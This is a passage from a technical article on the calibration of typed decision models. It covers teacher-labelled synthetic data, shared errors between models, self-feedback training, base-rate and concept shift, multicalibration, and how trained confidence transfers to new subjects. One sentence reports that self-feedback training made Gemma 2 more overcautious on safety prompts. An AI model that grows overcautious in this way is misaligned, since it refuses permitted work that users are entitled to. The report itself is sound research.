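which equals 1 minus the Brier penalty summed over the options. They estimate it by drawing 32 options at random from the model's own probabilities. A draw gains reward if it matches the outcome and loses some for each other draw that it matches. Without that loss, the model would do best by putting all its probability on the likeliest option. Like other typed models, this one could learn the same thing by supervised training, without any draws.

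Exact labels can also teach a model how often it gets a recognisable group of mazes wrong, but what it learns may not apply to questions that differ much from its training data. An early version of this-that-model-1.0 did no better than chance when mazes were given as JSON, a common data format, instead of as pictures made of text characters. After training on 60,200 new questions that showed mazes in several formats, it got 94% of the JSON questions right.

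Cheng and colleagues had trained the model to say which of five ranges the length of the shortest path through a maze falls into. They then asked it whether that length was even or odd. In mazes where the model had chosen the right range, it answered this second question correctly 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. It had learned to recognise what mazes in each range look like and wasn't computing the length. A model's confidence may therefore be justified for one question about a maze and worthless for another.

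### What a student inherits from its teacher

No program can compute whether a customer sounds frustrated. For such questions, a developer can create synthetic data by having language models write the cases and label them. The model that labels the cases is called the teacher, and the model that learns from the labels is called the student.

Take a group of cases that look alike to the student. The teacher labels 90% of them A, but the truth is A in only 75%. If the student gives A a probability of q, its average Brier penalty in training is

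0.9(1 − q)² + 0.1q² = 0.09 + (q − 0.9)²

On the teacher's labels, the penalty is lowest at q = 0.9, so the student learns to output 0.9. Against the truth, the penalty is 0.1875 + (q − 0.75)², which is lowest at 0.75. The student is therefore perfectly calibrated to its teacher but overconfident by 15 percentage points. More data from the same teacher will only bring the student closer to 0.9. If the developer tests the student on other cases labelled by that teacher, its ECE will be zero.

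If a right action gains 1 and a wrong one loses 4, a program that acts on the student's number will lose an average of 0.25 on each of these cases instead of gaining 0.5.

A more accurate teacher doesn't necessarily make the student better calibrated. Suppose the correct answer is A in 70% of a group of cases, and nothing in the text shows which ones. The most accurate teacher possible labels every case A, because A is always the most likely answer. The student sees only A and learns to give it a probability of 1.0, which is 30 points too high. The developer can avoid this by training the student on the teacher's probability of 0.7 instead of its labels, but only if the teacher is calibrated, and chat models often aren't.

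Random mistakes have the opposite effect. If the truth is A in 95% of a group and the teacher flips one label in ten at random, 86% of the labels will be A (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). The student will then be underconfident by nine points. A developer who knows only that the teacher is right 90% of the time can't tell whether the student will be overconfident or underconfident without some cases that have trustworthy labels.

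Labels from people can hide uncertainty too. *Decision 1.0* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), which presents six open typed decision models, describes how to turn an average human rating into a training target. An average of 3.4 becomes a probability of 0.6 for level 3 and 0.4 for level 4. The target keeps only some of the raters' disagreement. If one rater gives a 1 and another a 5, the average is 3, and the target puts all the probability on a level that neither chose.

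A student model can also pick up knowledge that makes it look better than it is. *JEV versus LLMs* points out that text written by a model carries what that model has learned. Training a student only on synthetic text could therefore still expose it to the questions and answers of public tests.

### What the generator decides

Whoever writes the generator also decides how common each answer is, how hard the cases are and how many of them are ambiguous. All three influence what the model learns about confidence, even if every label is correct.

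Snowflake's *Choosing the Right Jev-Class Model for Your SQL Pipeline* reports a test of a model's ability to detect personal, medical or confidential financial information in 3,000 synthetic items. The items were split equally among these three types and clean text, so three-quarters of the set was sensitive. A model trained on a set like this would learn to give a 75% chance of sensitive information when a text offers no clues, but few companies' files have that mix.

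The same test shows that a tool's error rate depends on how difficult the items are. Snowflake's own classification tool wrongly flagged 32.4% of the clean items, all of which were built to look sensitive. If half of them had been plainly harmless, the rate would have been about half as high. In training, difficulty affects how confident a model learns to be. If a generator writes only furious complaints and cheerful thank-you notes, a model can classify nearly all of them correctly from a few obvious words. It will learn to be 99% confident when it sees those words, but that confidence may not be justified for a sarcastic message from a real customer.

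Ambiguous cases are easy to leave out by accident. A common way to generate data is to choose the answer first and then ask a language model to write a case that fits it. If the language model does this well, every case has a clear answer, and the student model never trains on one for which 0.5 would be the right probability. Developers can add ambiguous cases on purpose, but they must avoid signalling which cases those are. Cheng and colleagues add an option to abstain to some of their training questions and remove the correct answer from only some of those, so that abstaining is right only when the correct answer is missing. If the option appeared only when it was right, the model would learn to pick it every time it appeared.

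### Several teachers can share a mistake

Having several models vote on the label for each case can fix a teacher's mistakes only if the models make different mistakes.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often they don't in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They had models rate essays, dialogues and chatbot answers that people had already rated on the same criteria, 5,003 judgments in all. The models were two typed decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and three fast, cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. For each decision model, the researchers picked its 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded ratings, which makes 84 errors. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on those 84 cases.

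| Decision model | Verdicts that repeated its error | Share | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 218 of 252 | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected share allows for habits that models have in common. For example, Jev and the three language models tend to rate lower than people on most of the sets. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated the expected share from how often each language model gave that same wrong rating to other cases with the same criterion and human label. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors, so a stronger set of models wouldn't have helped much.

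Some of these errors are debatable. Jev's 84 errors include 72 from sets with several human raters, and the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of those. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Even so, if a developer had labeled these cases by a vote of the three language models, the labels would have matched nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. A student trained on those labels with a proper score would have learned to make the same errors with high confidence.

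This doesn't show that TypeSafe trained Jev on labels from language models. Models that learned from much the same text could make the same mistakes independently, and Rao and Callison-Burch say their data can't distinguish between the possible causes.

The Decider's results may show what human labels add. On essays by English learners, its ratings exactly matched the human ones 47% or 51% of the time, depending on the question type, compared with 13% or 15% for Jev. Human raters matched each other 51% of the time. Most of the Decider's training data come from a collection of public datasets that includes human ratings. But Rao and Callison-Burch regard the essay result as unexplained, and nobody has retrained the Decider without those datasets to see whether it would still do as well.

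### When a model supplies its own labels

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) do without a teacher in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*. Their method needs only a set of questions. The model writes ten responses to each question, each beginning with a different word or part of a word. The method finds the answer in each response and measures how far the most probable token was ahead of the next most probable one. If the model gave one token 0.90 and the next 0.06, the lead is 0.84. The average lead over the answer's tokens is the model's confidence in that answer. The researchers then train a reward model to prefer the more confident responses and use reinforcement learning to make the original model produce more like them.

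| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy (school science) | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.161 | 0.051 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 61.1% | 0.251 | 0.196 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith (arithmetic) | 79.4% | 78.1% | 0.208 | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K (school maths) | 53.7% | 58.6% | 0.429 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 2, MultiArith | 98.1% | 98.8% | 0.074 | 0.078 |
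| Gemma 2, GSM8K | 85.6% | 88.1% | 0.122 | 0.125 |

Rewarding confidence produced the biggest success in the table, Gemma 2 on ARC Easy, because the model had been underconfident. It got only 3% of the questions wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.03 of its original ECE of 0.161, and underconfidence accounts for the rest. Qwen2.5-7B was instead overconfident on GSM8K. After training, it got 41.4% of the answers wrong and had an ECE of 0.419, which is about what a model would get if its confidence were near 100% on every answer. Its ECE improved slightly because it got more answers right, but its confidence was no better a guide to which answers were right.

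Self-feedback can't expose a mistake that the model makes consistently. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions ten times and never changes its answer to any of them. It gets 80 questions right and has a fixed misconception about the other 20. Its answers agree perfectly in both groups, so a label based on agreement can't separate them. A label based on the lead between tokens can't either, if the model is equally sure of its misconceptions. The method never uses the true answers, so swapping the answer key for a different one would change neither the training nor the resulting confidence.

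In one of van Niekerk and colleagues' examples, the question is what you gain by thinking hard while you study a new subject, and the right answer is "knowledge". Before training, the model chose "fatigue" with a probability of 0.993. After training, it still chose "fatigue", but with a probability of 0.712. The lower confidence is an improvement, but it is still far too high for a wrong answer.

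Self-feedback can use the inconsistency in a model's own answers. If a model answers A six times out of ten and B four times, that split is a reason for lower confidence, and training can bring the model's stated confidence into line with it. But without outside labels, nobody knows whether 60% agreement means a 60% chance of being right.

The method can also strengthen a model's existing tendencies. When van Niekerk and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on a set of prompts about safety, it became even more overcautious. They suspect that the same process could worsen a model's harmful tendencies.

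### What open models learned from

Developers of open typed decision models have mostly mixed synthetic data with data labelled by people:

| Model | Synthetic data | Human-labelled data | Reported calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| this-that-model-1.0 | Maze questions with computed answers | No full list published | Typical error of 11 points against known probabilities; no ECE |
| Perplexity's Decider | Cases labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol, number not published | Much of a large collection of public datasets | ECE of 0.084 and 0.148 on two sets |
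| Lux-9B | Questions generated from explicit rules | Reading, inference and rating datasets | ECE of 0.056 |
| Lex-0.6B | 6,000 generated business decisions, partly labelled by a teacher | In the model it started from | Worse than a Laya model on the same test |
| Laya | Not reported | Not reported | No general figure |

The Decider has 27 billion parameters and was trained on 626,033 examples, of which 530,103 came from the collection of public datasets. Rao and Callison-Burch measured its calibration on yes/no criteria and found an ECE of 0.084 on students' chemistry answers and 0.148 on chatbot replies about health, where it was overconfident at both ends of the scale. Jev's ECE on the same two sets was between 0.056 and 0.096.

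Liu and colleagues developed six models, including Lux and Lex. They trained Lux on 24,000 examples with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, then recalibrated it by dividing its raw scores by a constant. On a set of questions from another project, Lux had an ECE of 0.056 and Jev had 0.034. Liu and colleagues say they did not train Lux on Jev's answers.

Of the models here, Lex comes closest to being trained by a teacher. Its 6,000 training decisions cover customer service, invoices, security incidents and records of what AI agents did. Training gave equal weight to probabilities derived from a teacher and to definite labels. On 2,000 test decisions, Lex was right 78.2% of the time and a version of Laya specialised for such work 76.6%, a difference that may be due to chance. Laya's probabilities were better. Neither result is much evidence about inherited errors, because the test decisions came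 from the same collection as Lex's training data.

Laya is a family of small models with 322 to 421 million parameters, according to *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026). Tang and Zheng list Laya's training method as not reported, so the models can't serve as evidence for or against any kind of training data.

Training on a lot of data doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Our Own Jev* (2026) lists an open model, imajev, that learned from about a million decisions. Before recalibration, its calibration error on the hardest questions was 0.113.

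this-that-model-1.0 relies on computed answers more than the others do, and it beat Jev on a set of 68 maze questions that a third party had published. Its Brier score was 0.042, compared with 0.133 for Jev. But the questions came from the simulator that Cheng and colleagues also used, and the difference in accuracy rests on 12 questions.

Cheng and colleagues also started from an existing public model called decider-2b. Snowflake tested a model of the same name and says its training data included part of BANKING77, a public dataset of bank customers' questions. On other questions from that dataset, the model Snowflake tested picked the right category 97% of the time, even among closely related kinds of payment request. In Snowflake's synthetic test, it found only 61% of the sensitive items, while Jev found 99%. These figures measure accuracy, not calibration, but they are consistent with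 the maze experiments, in which models did best on the kinds of question they had trained on.

The open models therefore can't show how well a model would be calibrated if it learned only from synthetic data. Liu and colleagues warn that their models differ in starting point and training method, so even comparisons within the family don't isolate the effect of the data. To isolate it, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one on a teacher's labels and the other on human labels for the same cases, then check both against human labels for new cases.

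## Why calibration can fail on new data

Each customer's data contain a different mix of cases from the data a model learns from. Molas therefore argues that Jev's promise of calibrated probabilities can't hold in general. Calibration depends on the cases as well as the model, but Jev gives every company the same probability for the same text and question. Suppose Jev gives some emails a 0.7 probability of being spam, and 70% of them are spam at company A but 55% are at company B. Jev is then calibrated for A and overconfident for B, even if both companies define spam the same way.

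The premise is uncontroversial. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025), for example, defines a classifier as calibrated with respect to a given dataset. Whether Molas's conclusion follows depends on how the two companies' data differ:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Right probability for the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
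| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The chance of the label, given the input | Same |
| Label shift | How common each label is (the base rate) | What inputs with a given label look like | Different |
| Concept shift | How the label depends on the input | Possibly nothing | Different |

### When only the mix of inputs changes

Suppose two companies receive the same kinds of message in different proportions, but any given message has the same chance of being a refund request at both. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that a model that gives the true probability for every input stays calibrated under this kind of shift, provided the new data contain no inputs that were impossible in the training data. Miscalibration here is the gap between the model's probability and the true one, averaged over all inputs.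 If the gap is zero for every input, the average is zero however often each input occurs.

So Molas's conclusion doesn't hold for covariate shift, at least in principle. But the theorem requires much more than ordinary calibration, which only requires the stated probability to match the model's average accuracy over all the inputs that get that probability. For example, the model from the section on rewards states 0.7 for two kinds of case it can't tell apart, but it is right on 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones.

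| Share of easy cases | Share of hard cases | Stated probability | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.70 | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 | 70% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.70 | 54% |

The model is perfectly calibrated only in the middle row. Language models are likely to have this problem because people use them for very different tasks. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations to mathematical papers. Its average confidence over both can still match its average accuracy.

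In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) report a real case very similar to the invented one. They estimated how likely each answer from the open model Qwen3-8B was to be right, and calibrated these estimates separately for each topic. Among computer-security answers with an estimate between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right. But when the model's written reasoning compared several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The average estimate was about 76% in both groups. If nine in ten of these answers had come from the first group, accuracy would have been 54%.

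Recalibration doesn't remove such differences, because it gives all cases with the same score the same new probability. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls the resulting error the grouping loss. In the example with equal shares, the model's average Brier score is 0.21. A model that could tell easy cases from hard ones would score 0.17, so the grouping loss is 0.04, while the calibration error is zero. *Beyond calibration* reports that calibrated image and text models, including recalibrated ones, still have considerable differences of this kind. Grouping loss is also much harder to measure than calibration error, because it depends on the true probability for each input, which is known only for artificial data.

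The theorem doesn't cover inputs unlike anything in the training data. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, proposes that a model should become less confident as an input gets farther from its training examples. He replaces the softmax with

p_i = (2 + q)^(d × z_i) / Σ (2 + q)^(d × z_j)

Here z_i is the raw score of option i, and q counts how many of the nearest training examples, starting from the closest, the model classified correctly and in the same way as the new input. The number d lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the distance to the nearest training example grows. With two options, raw scores of 2 and 0, and q = 8, the higher-scoring option gets a probability of 0.99 at d = 1, 0.91 at d = 0.5 and 0.50 at d = 0. The value of d is 0 when the new input is farther from its nearest training example than any input in a labelled set held out for this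 purpose.

This would stop a program from acting on an unfamiliar case, but it doesn't make the probability accurate. If the model is right on 85% of its unfamiliar cases, a stated probability of 0.50 is 35 percentage points too low.

### When base rates change

Suppose a phrase appears in 40% of spam and 10% of legitimate email. It is four times as common in spam, so its likelihood ratio is 4. At company A, half of all email is spam. Of 1,000 emails, 200 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones contain the phrase, so the right probability of spam for an email with the phrase is 200/250, or 0.80. At company B, only 10% of email is spam, so 40 spam messages and 90 legitimate ones out of 1,000 emails contain the phrase, and the right probability is 40/130, or 0.31.

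Bayes' theorem gives the same result in one step. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it times the likelihood ratio, which is 4 here. The odds start at 1 to 1 at company A and 1 to 9 at company B, so they become 4 to 1 and 4 to 9.

Molas is right about this kind of shift. If a model's input is only the email, it has to return the same number for both companies, and that number will be wrong for at least one of them. Better training on the original data can't fix this. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible rule for the original data needs a correction when base rates change.

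Differences in base rates harm calibration most when the text is ambiguous. If an email contains strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the right probability is 0.999 at company A and 0.991 at company B, and most programs would treat the two alike. Many of the questions TypeSafe recommends for Jev are about what a message says, and the text often makes those answers clear. Base rates matter more when the question is about something the text only hints at, such as whether a customer will leave.

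A base-rate shift can also be hard to notice, because it can leave the model's ranking of cases (measured by AUROC) unchanged. Van Amsterdam relates this to the direction of causation. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms. If the disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, a model's AUROC doesn't change but its calibration does. When a model predicts future heart attacks from age and cholesterol, the evidence comes before the outcome. A new mix of patients can then change the AUROC without affecting the calibration of a model that gives true probabilities.

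He checked part of this against 1,170 published tests of 342 models for heart and vascular disease. As he predicted, the relative change in AUROC between the original study and later tests had about eight times as much variance for forecasting models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the tests concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration figures, so he couldn't test the prediction about calibration. Spam filtering resembles diagnosis because the sender's purpose produces the text, so if that prediction holds, a model like Jev could rank spam equally well at a hundred companies without being calibrated at any of them.

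### Telling the model the base rate

A user who knows both base rates can correct the model's output. A drop in the base rate from 50% to 10% divides the odds by nine, so a predicted probability of 0.80 becomes 0.31. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that the best recalibration after a base-rate shift is ordinary recalibration followed by a correction for the shift. But the correction requires knowing the base rate the model learned, and TypeSafe hasn't published its training data.

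The new base rate can sometimes be estimated without labelling any new cases. If a filter flags 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate email, and it flags 17% of a company's email, then about 10% of that email is spam (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17). *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) also estimates the calibration error on unlabelled new data. Such methods assume that spam looks the same in the original and new data, and they need labelled examples from the original data, which TypeSafe may have but its customers don't.

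Another approach is to put the base rate in the input. A Jev user could add to the state that about 10% of the company's email is spam. This undermines Molas's argument, because companies A and B would no longer send the same input. If the right probability depends only on the email and the stated rate, a base-rate shift only changes the mix of inputs, and a model that gives the true probability for every input stays calibrated.

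To use the stated rate, a model must separate the strength of the evidence from how common spam was in its training data, then combine that evidence with the stated rate by Bayes' theorem. The calculation is simple with raw scores, since changing the rate from 50% to 10% subtracts about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) from the score for spam, whatever the email contains. The model must also recognise which emails the rate describes. A spam rate for a company's inbox doesn't apply to messages that have already passed another spam filter.

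A proper score rewards the model for learning this only if the rate varies in training. Suppose half the training inboxes have the 50% rate and half the 10% rate, and each input states the rate. Over both kinds of inbox, 63% of emails with the phrase are spam, so a model that ignores the stated rate would do best by answering 0.63 for all of them. Its average Brier penalty on those emails would be about 0.055 higher than that of a model that uses the rate. If every inbox had the same rate, ignoring it would not raise the penalty.

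The maze model in the previous section learned to combine a stated reliability with the layout of the maze, so a small typed model can learn something similar on one kind of problem. It is doubtful that Jev can do it. Molas cites a user who told Jev that a coin was fair and got a probability of 0.92 for heads.

### When a label means something else

Suppose one firm calls a message urgent if it needs an answer the same day, and another only if a customer's service is down. A customer writes that an invoice is wrong and payment is due tomorrow. The right probability of "urgent" might be 0.95 at the first firm and 0.05 at the second. If the question is just "Is this urgent?", the best compromise is 0.5, which is off by 0.45 for both. More data from other firms can only show how often firms use each definition.

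Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) state in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* that when the probability of a label given the input differs between places, no single model is optimal in all of them. Supplying the definition helps, as supplying the base rate does, because it makes the inputs differ between places too. But a written definition rarely settles every case, and the labels may also reflect habits that the firm's staff never wrote down.

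Missing information has the same effect even when two firms agree on a definition. If one firm's contracts guarantee important customers a reply within an hour, a bland message from one of them may be urgent. Unless the developer includes the contract in the state, the model receives the same text from both firms and can't account for the difference. Van Amsterdam warns that calibration can fail when something outside the model's inputs changes.

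### Calibration within many groups

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap, such as billing questions, messages in Spanish and messages from new customers. This is stricter than calibration on average, which is too weak, but it doesn't hold the model to the unrealistic standard of knowing the true probability for every input.

A multicalibration algorithm starts with an existing model and labelled examples. It finds a group for which one of the model's stated probabilities is far from the observed frequency, changes that probability to the observed frequency for the group, and repeats until no large gap remains. In the example with equal shares of easy and hard cases, the algorithm might first lower the probability for hard cases from 0.7 to 0.5, which reduces the average Brier score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Raising the probability for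 easy cases to 0.9 reduces the score by another 0.02, to 0.17. The model is then calibrated for any mix of easy and hard cases.

The general condition, in the form Wu and colleagues use, is

E[h(X) × (Y − f(X)) | f(X) = v] = 0

for every stated probability v and every weighting h in a chosen set. Here f(X) is the model's probability. A weighting of 1 inside a group and 0 outside it gives calibration within that group. Other weightings can represent a different mix of inputs. To turn the training mix into a customer's mix, give each input the weight

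w(X) = frequency in the customer's data / frequency in the training data

which statisticians call the density ratio. If this ratio is in the chosen set, the model stays calibrated on the customer's data, provided the right probability for each input is unchanged.

In the example, going from equal shares to 10% easy and 90% hard gives weights of 0.2 and 1.8. For the original model, which states 0.7 for everything, the left side of the condition is

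0.5 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.7) + 0.5 × 1.8 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.16

This equals the gap between the stated 70% and the actual accuracy of 54%. A developer who checked this weighting would therefore have found the failure from the training data alone, before any customer had that mix.

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on two US health surveys with different mixes of people. Models learned from one survey and estimated what share of the other's participants died within 15 years. The rate was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second. An ordinary model's estimate was off by 1.1 percentage points, and a multicalibrated model's by 0.5. For people aged 18 to 24, whose true rate was 2.2%, the errors were 6.0 and 1.8 points. For people aged 75 and over, multicalibration increased the error from 0.5 to 2.2 points.

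These are errors in group averages, which are easier to get right than the frequency at each stated probability. Kim and colleagues' main theorem also concerns averages and needs only multiaccuracy, a weaker condition than multicalibration. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration itself carries over to a new mix of inputs.

All these guarantees depend on choosing weightings that fit the shift. Kim and colleagues showed this by exaggerating the differences between two sets of interviews about voting. A model corrected with decision trees, which divide people by a series of yes/no questions, had low error when the exaggerated shift also followed a decision tree, but considerable error when it followed a smooth formula. In Fedorova and colleagues' computer-security example, groups based on topic similarly couldn't reveal an error that depended on how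 the model had reasoned.

Multicalibration also needs more data than plain calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, if the number of groups can grow as the permitted error ε shrinks, the number of examples required grows roughly as 1/ε³. For plain calibration, it grows as 1/ε². Reducing the error from 0.10 to 0.01 therefore takes about 1,000 times as many examples for multicalibration, compared with 100 times for plain calibration. With a fixed number of groups, the number of examples required for multicalibration also grows as 1/ε², but ten overlapping groups can divide the inputs into 1,024 cells.

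The definition that Fedorova and colleagues use gives small groups weaker protection, because it allows a group's average squared error to be larger in proportion to how rare the group is. If the limit for the whole dataset corresponds to a typical error of 1 percentage point, a group that makes up 1% of the data can have a typical error of 10 points. A customer whose messages all belong to that group would see the 10-point error.

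Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to concept shift by letting the weightings depend on the label as well as the input. Their version requires each stated probability to mean the same thing in every setting. To meet this requirement, a model may have to leave out useful information. For example, if "outage" signals urgency at both firms but "invoice" does so at only one, the model cannot use "invoice". If the set of weightings is too broad, no model can meet the requirement.

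The method was tested on three real prediction tasks. It reduced the typical error from 0.487 to 0.428 when predicting incomes in unfamiliar occupations, while a model trained on data from those occupations reached 0.332. For ship power consumption, the error fell from 1.92 to 1.61, compared with 1.18 for a model trained on data from the new conditions. The method made almost no difference to estimates of poverty from satellite images. These figures measure the accuracy of numerical predictions, not calibration, but they suggest that training on data from the place where a model will be used helps more than a robust training method.

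### What synthetic data would have to achieve

A model trained only on synthetic data could be calibrated for every customer if it gave the right probability for each input, and if each input contained everything relevant that differs between customers. The developer would have to generate every kind of text that customers send, with labels that are right as often as they would be in reality. The developer would also have to vary base rates and definitions across examples and include them in the input. The model would have to learn to tell easy cases from hard ones, or at least be calibrated within enough groups to cover customers' different mixes of cases.

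The mathematics doesn't rule this out, and a generator has advantages over records from one company. It can present the same message under twenty definitions of "urgent" and a dozen base rates, with labels that change to match. It can also produce as many examples of a rare group as multicalibration needs. The groups may not need to cover every subject. Fedorova and colleagues calibrated only on features of the model's reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or checked a step, and calibration across topics improved too. If errors generally depend more on how a model reaches an answer than on what the question is about, a manageable set of groups could protect many users. However, Jev writes no reasoning, so TypeSafe would have to find such features elsewhere.

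Every calibration guarantee covers only shifts that somebody has described in advance. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) calls the problem "hopeless" when the density ratio is unknown and can take any form. A developer who has never seen a customer's data has to guess what it looks like. If the synthetic complaints differ from real ones in wording, length or tone, the text under each label has changed as well as how common the label is. Neither stating a base rate nor reweighting the synthetic examples corrects for that. Tests on more output from the same generator won't reveal the difference.

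The approach also requires users to know their base rate, and a company with no labelled examples often doesn't. A company could label 200 emails and estimate a spam rate of 10% with a standard error of about two percentage points, but it could use the same labels to recalibrate Jev directly, which would correct for other differences too.

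## What experiments show about transfer to new subjects

Researchers can test transfer directly by training a model's confidence on some subjects and measuring it on others. RLCR and CALIBER lowered calibration error on most datasets outside their training data, though the remaining errors were often large. These results don't show whether the models learned to tell when they are likely to be wrong, which should help on any subject, or only how often they are right on the kinds of question they trained on.

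### Ten models that predicted their own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied this with ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each model to predict how well it would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it.

There were about 12,000 questions on academic subjects, 120,000 on medicine and 120,000 arithmetic problems generated by a program. The academic and arithmetic questions came in versions with four and ten options, which made five datasets. Yax and colleagues split each dataset by topic. For example, models trained on biology, law, physics and eight other academic categories were tested on computer science, history and philosophy. In arithmetic, the test topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, which is close to the training topics of one-digit addition and two-digit multiplication.

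The training target was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. A small added layer, called a probe, converted the network's final activations into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the probe and some extra parameters in the network to reduce the squared difference between this number and the target. This is supervised learning, but it penalizes squared error, as the Brier score does, and the targets depend on a correct answer key.

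Before training, the confidence that the models wrote down had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. After training, the average correlation was 0.73. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the confidence came from written text before training and from the probe afterwards, but the improvement held for every model and dataset.

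### Accuracy and consistency

Yax and colleagues then looked at what the trained confidence followed. One candidate is accuracy, the probability the model gives to the correct option. The other is output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whichever option they favour. With M options, it is

1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Suppose that A is the correct answer to a question with four options:

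| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Consistency is the same in the first and last rows, although the model is almost always right in one and almost always wrong in the other. So if a model's confidence follows its consistency, a plot of confidence against accuracy will be U-shaped, with high confidence at both ends.

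On the medical questions, Yax and colleagues found that one model's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model, Qwen3.5-9B, never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level expected from guessing, even though its accuracy was near zero on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

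To find out whether arithmetic itself made the difference, they tested every trained model on all five datasets. The last column below is the correlation with accuracy minus the correlation with consistency, averaged over the models:

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 |

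For the models trained on arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy only on arithmetic. On other subjects, it followed consistency, as it did for the models trained on academic subjects or medicine.

Yax and colleagues also measured how similar each of the 38,581 test questions was to its 100 closest training questions. The less similar a test question was, the closer the model's confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). But the arithmetic questions are also much simpler than the others, so similarity alone may not determine which signal the model uses.

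On academic and medical questions, the models' confidence followed consistency early in training. With more training, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test topics. In effect, the models memorised which training questions they got wrong. On arithmetic, confidence began to follow accuracy almost immediately, probably because the questions are so alike.

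A network computes its answer probabilities from its final activations, so a probe at the end of the network might only be measuring how concentrated those probabilities are. Yax and colleagues therefore retrained all the models with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence became less informative, with a correlation of 0.55 with accuracy, but it still followed consistency on academic and medical questions. On arithmetic, the advantage for accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.02.

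### Why consistency misses some errors

Like self-feedback, confidence that tracks consistency can't distinguish a firmly held false belief from a true one. Yax and colleagues think such errors may be undetectable from inside the model.

Consistency is still useful because a competent model's consistent answers are usually right, but how often they are right varies by subject. Suppose a model learns to give its consistent answers a confidence of 0.9 because 90% of them are right in the training subjects. It will still give them 0.9 on a new subject where only 60% are right.

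This result is less hopeful than that of *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, which reported a well-calibrated estimate of correctness in models' activations. On unfamiliar subjects, the confidence a network can report may largely reflect how settled its answer is, rather than how likely it is to be correct. TypeSafe's confidence value for Choice and Score questions also measures how concentrated the probabilities are, so it can't reveal when a model is settled on a wrong answer either.

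The experiment's implications for Jev's probabilities are less clear. Yax and colleagues trained a separate number and left the answers unchanged, whereas training a typed decision model with a proper score changes the answer probabilities. If the training data include cases where the model is confidently wrong, training will lower the probabilities it gives those wrong answers. The experiment suggests that such corrections may not carry over to subjects unlike the training data, but nobody has repeated it on a typed model. It also covered only fairly small models, which answered factual questions without reasoning.

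### Lower confidence and better self-knowledge

Most work on transfer reports ECE, which can fall even if a model gains no "self-knowledge", used here to mean the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Language models usually start out overconfident, so training that makes a model less confident about everything will reduce its ECE on almost any new subject.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions on a new subject. It gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.98, and 60% of these are right. It gives the other half 0.88, and 40% of these are right. The table compares it with three other models that also get half of the questions right:

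| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Refinement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 or 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| All confidences lowered by 0.40 | 0.58 or 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
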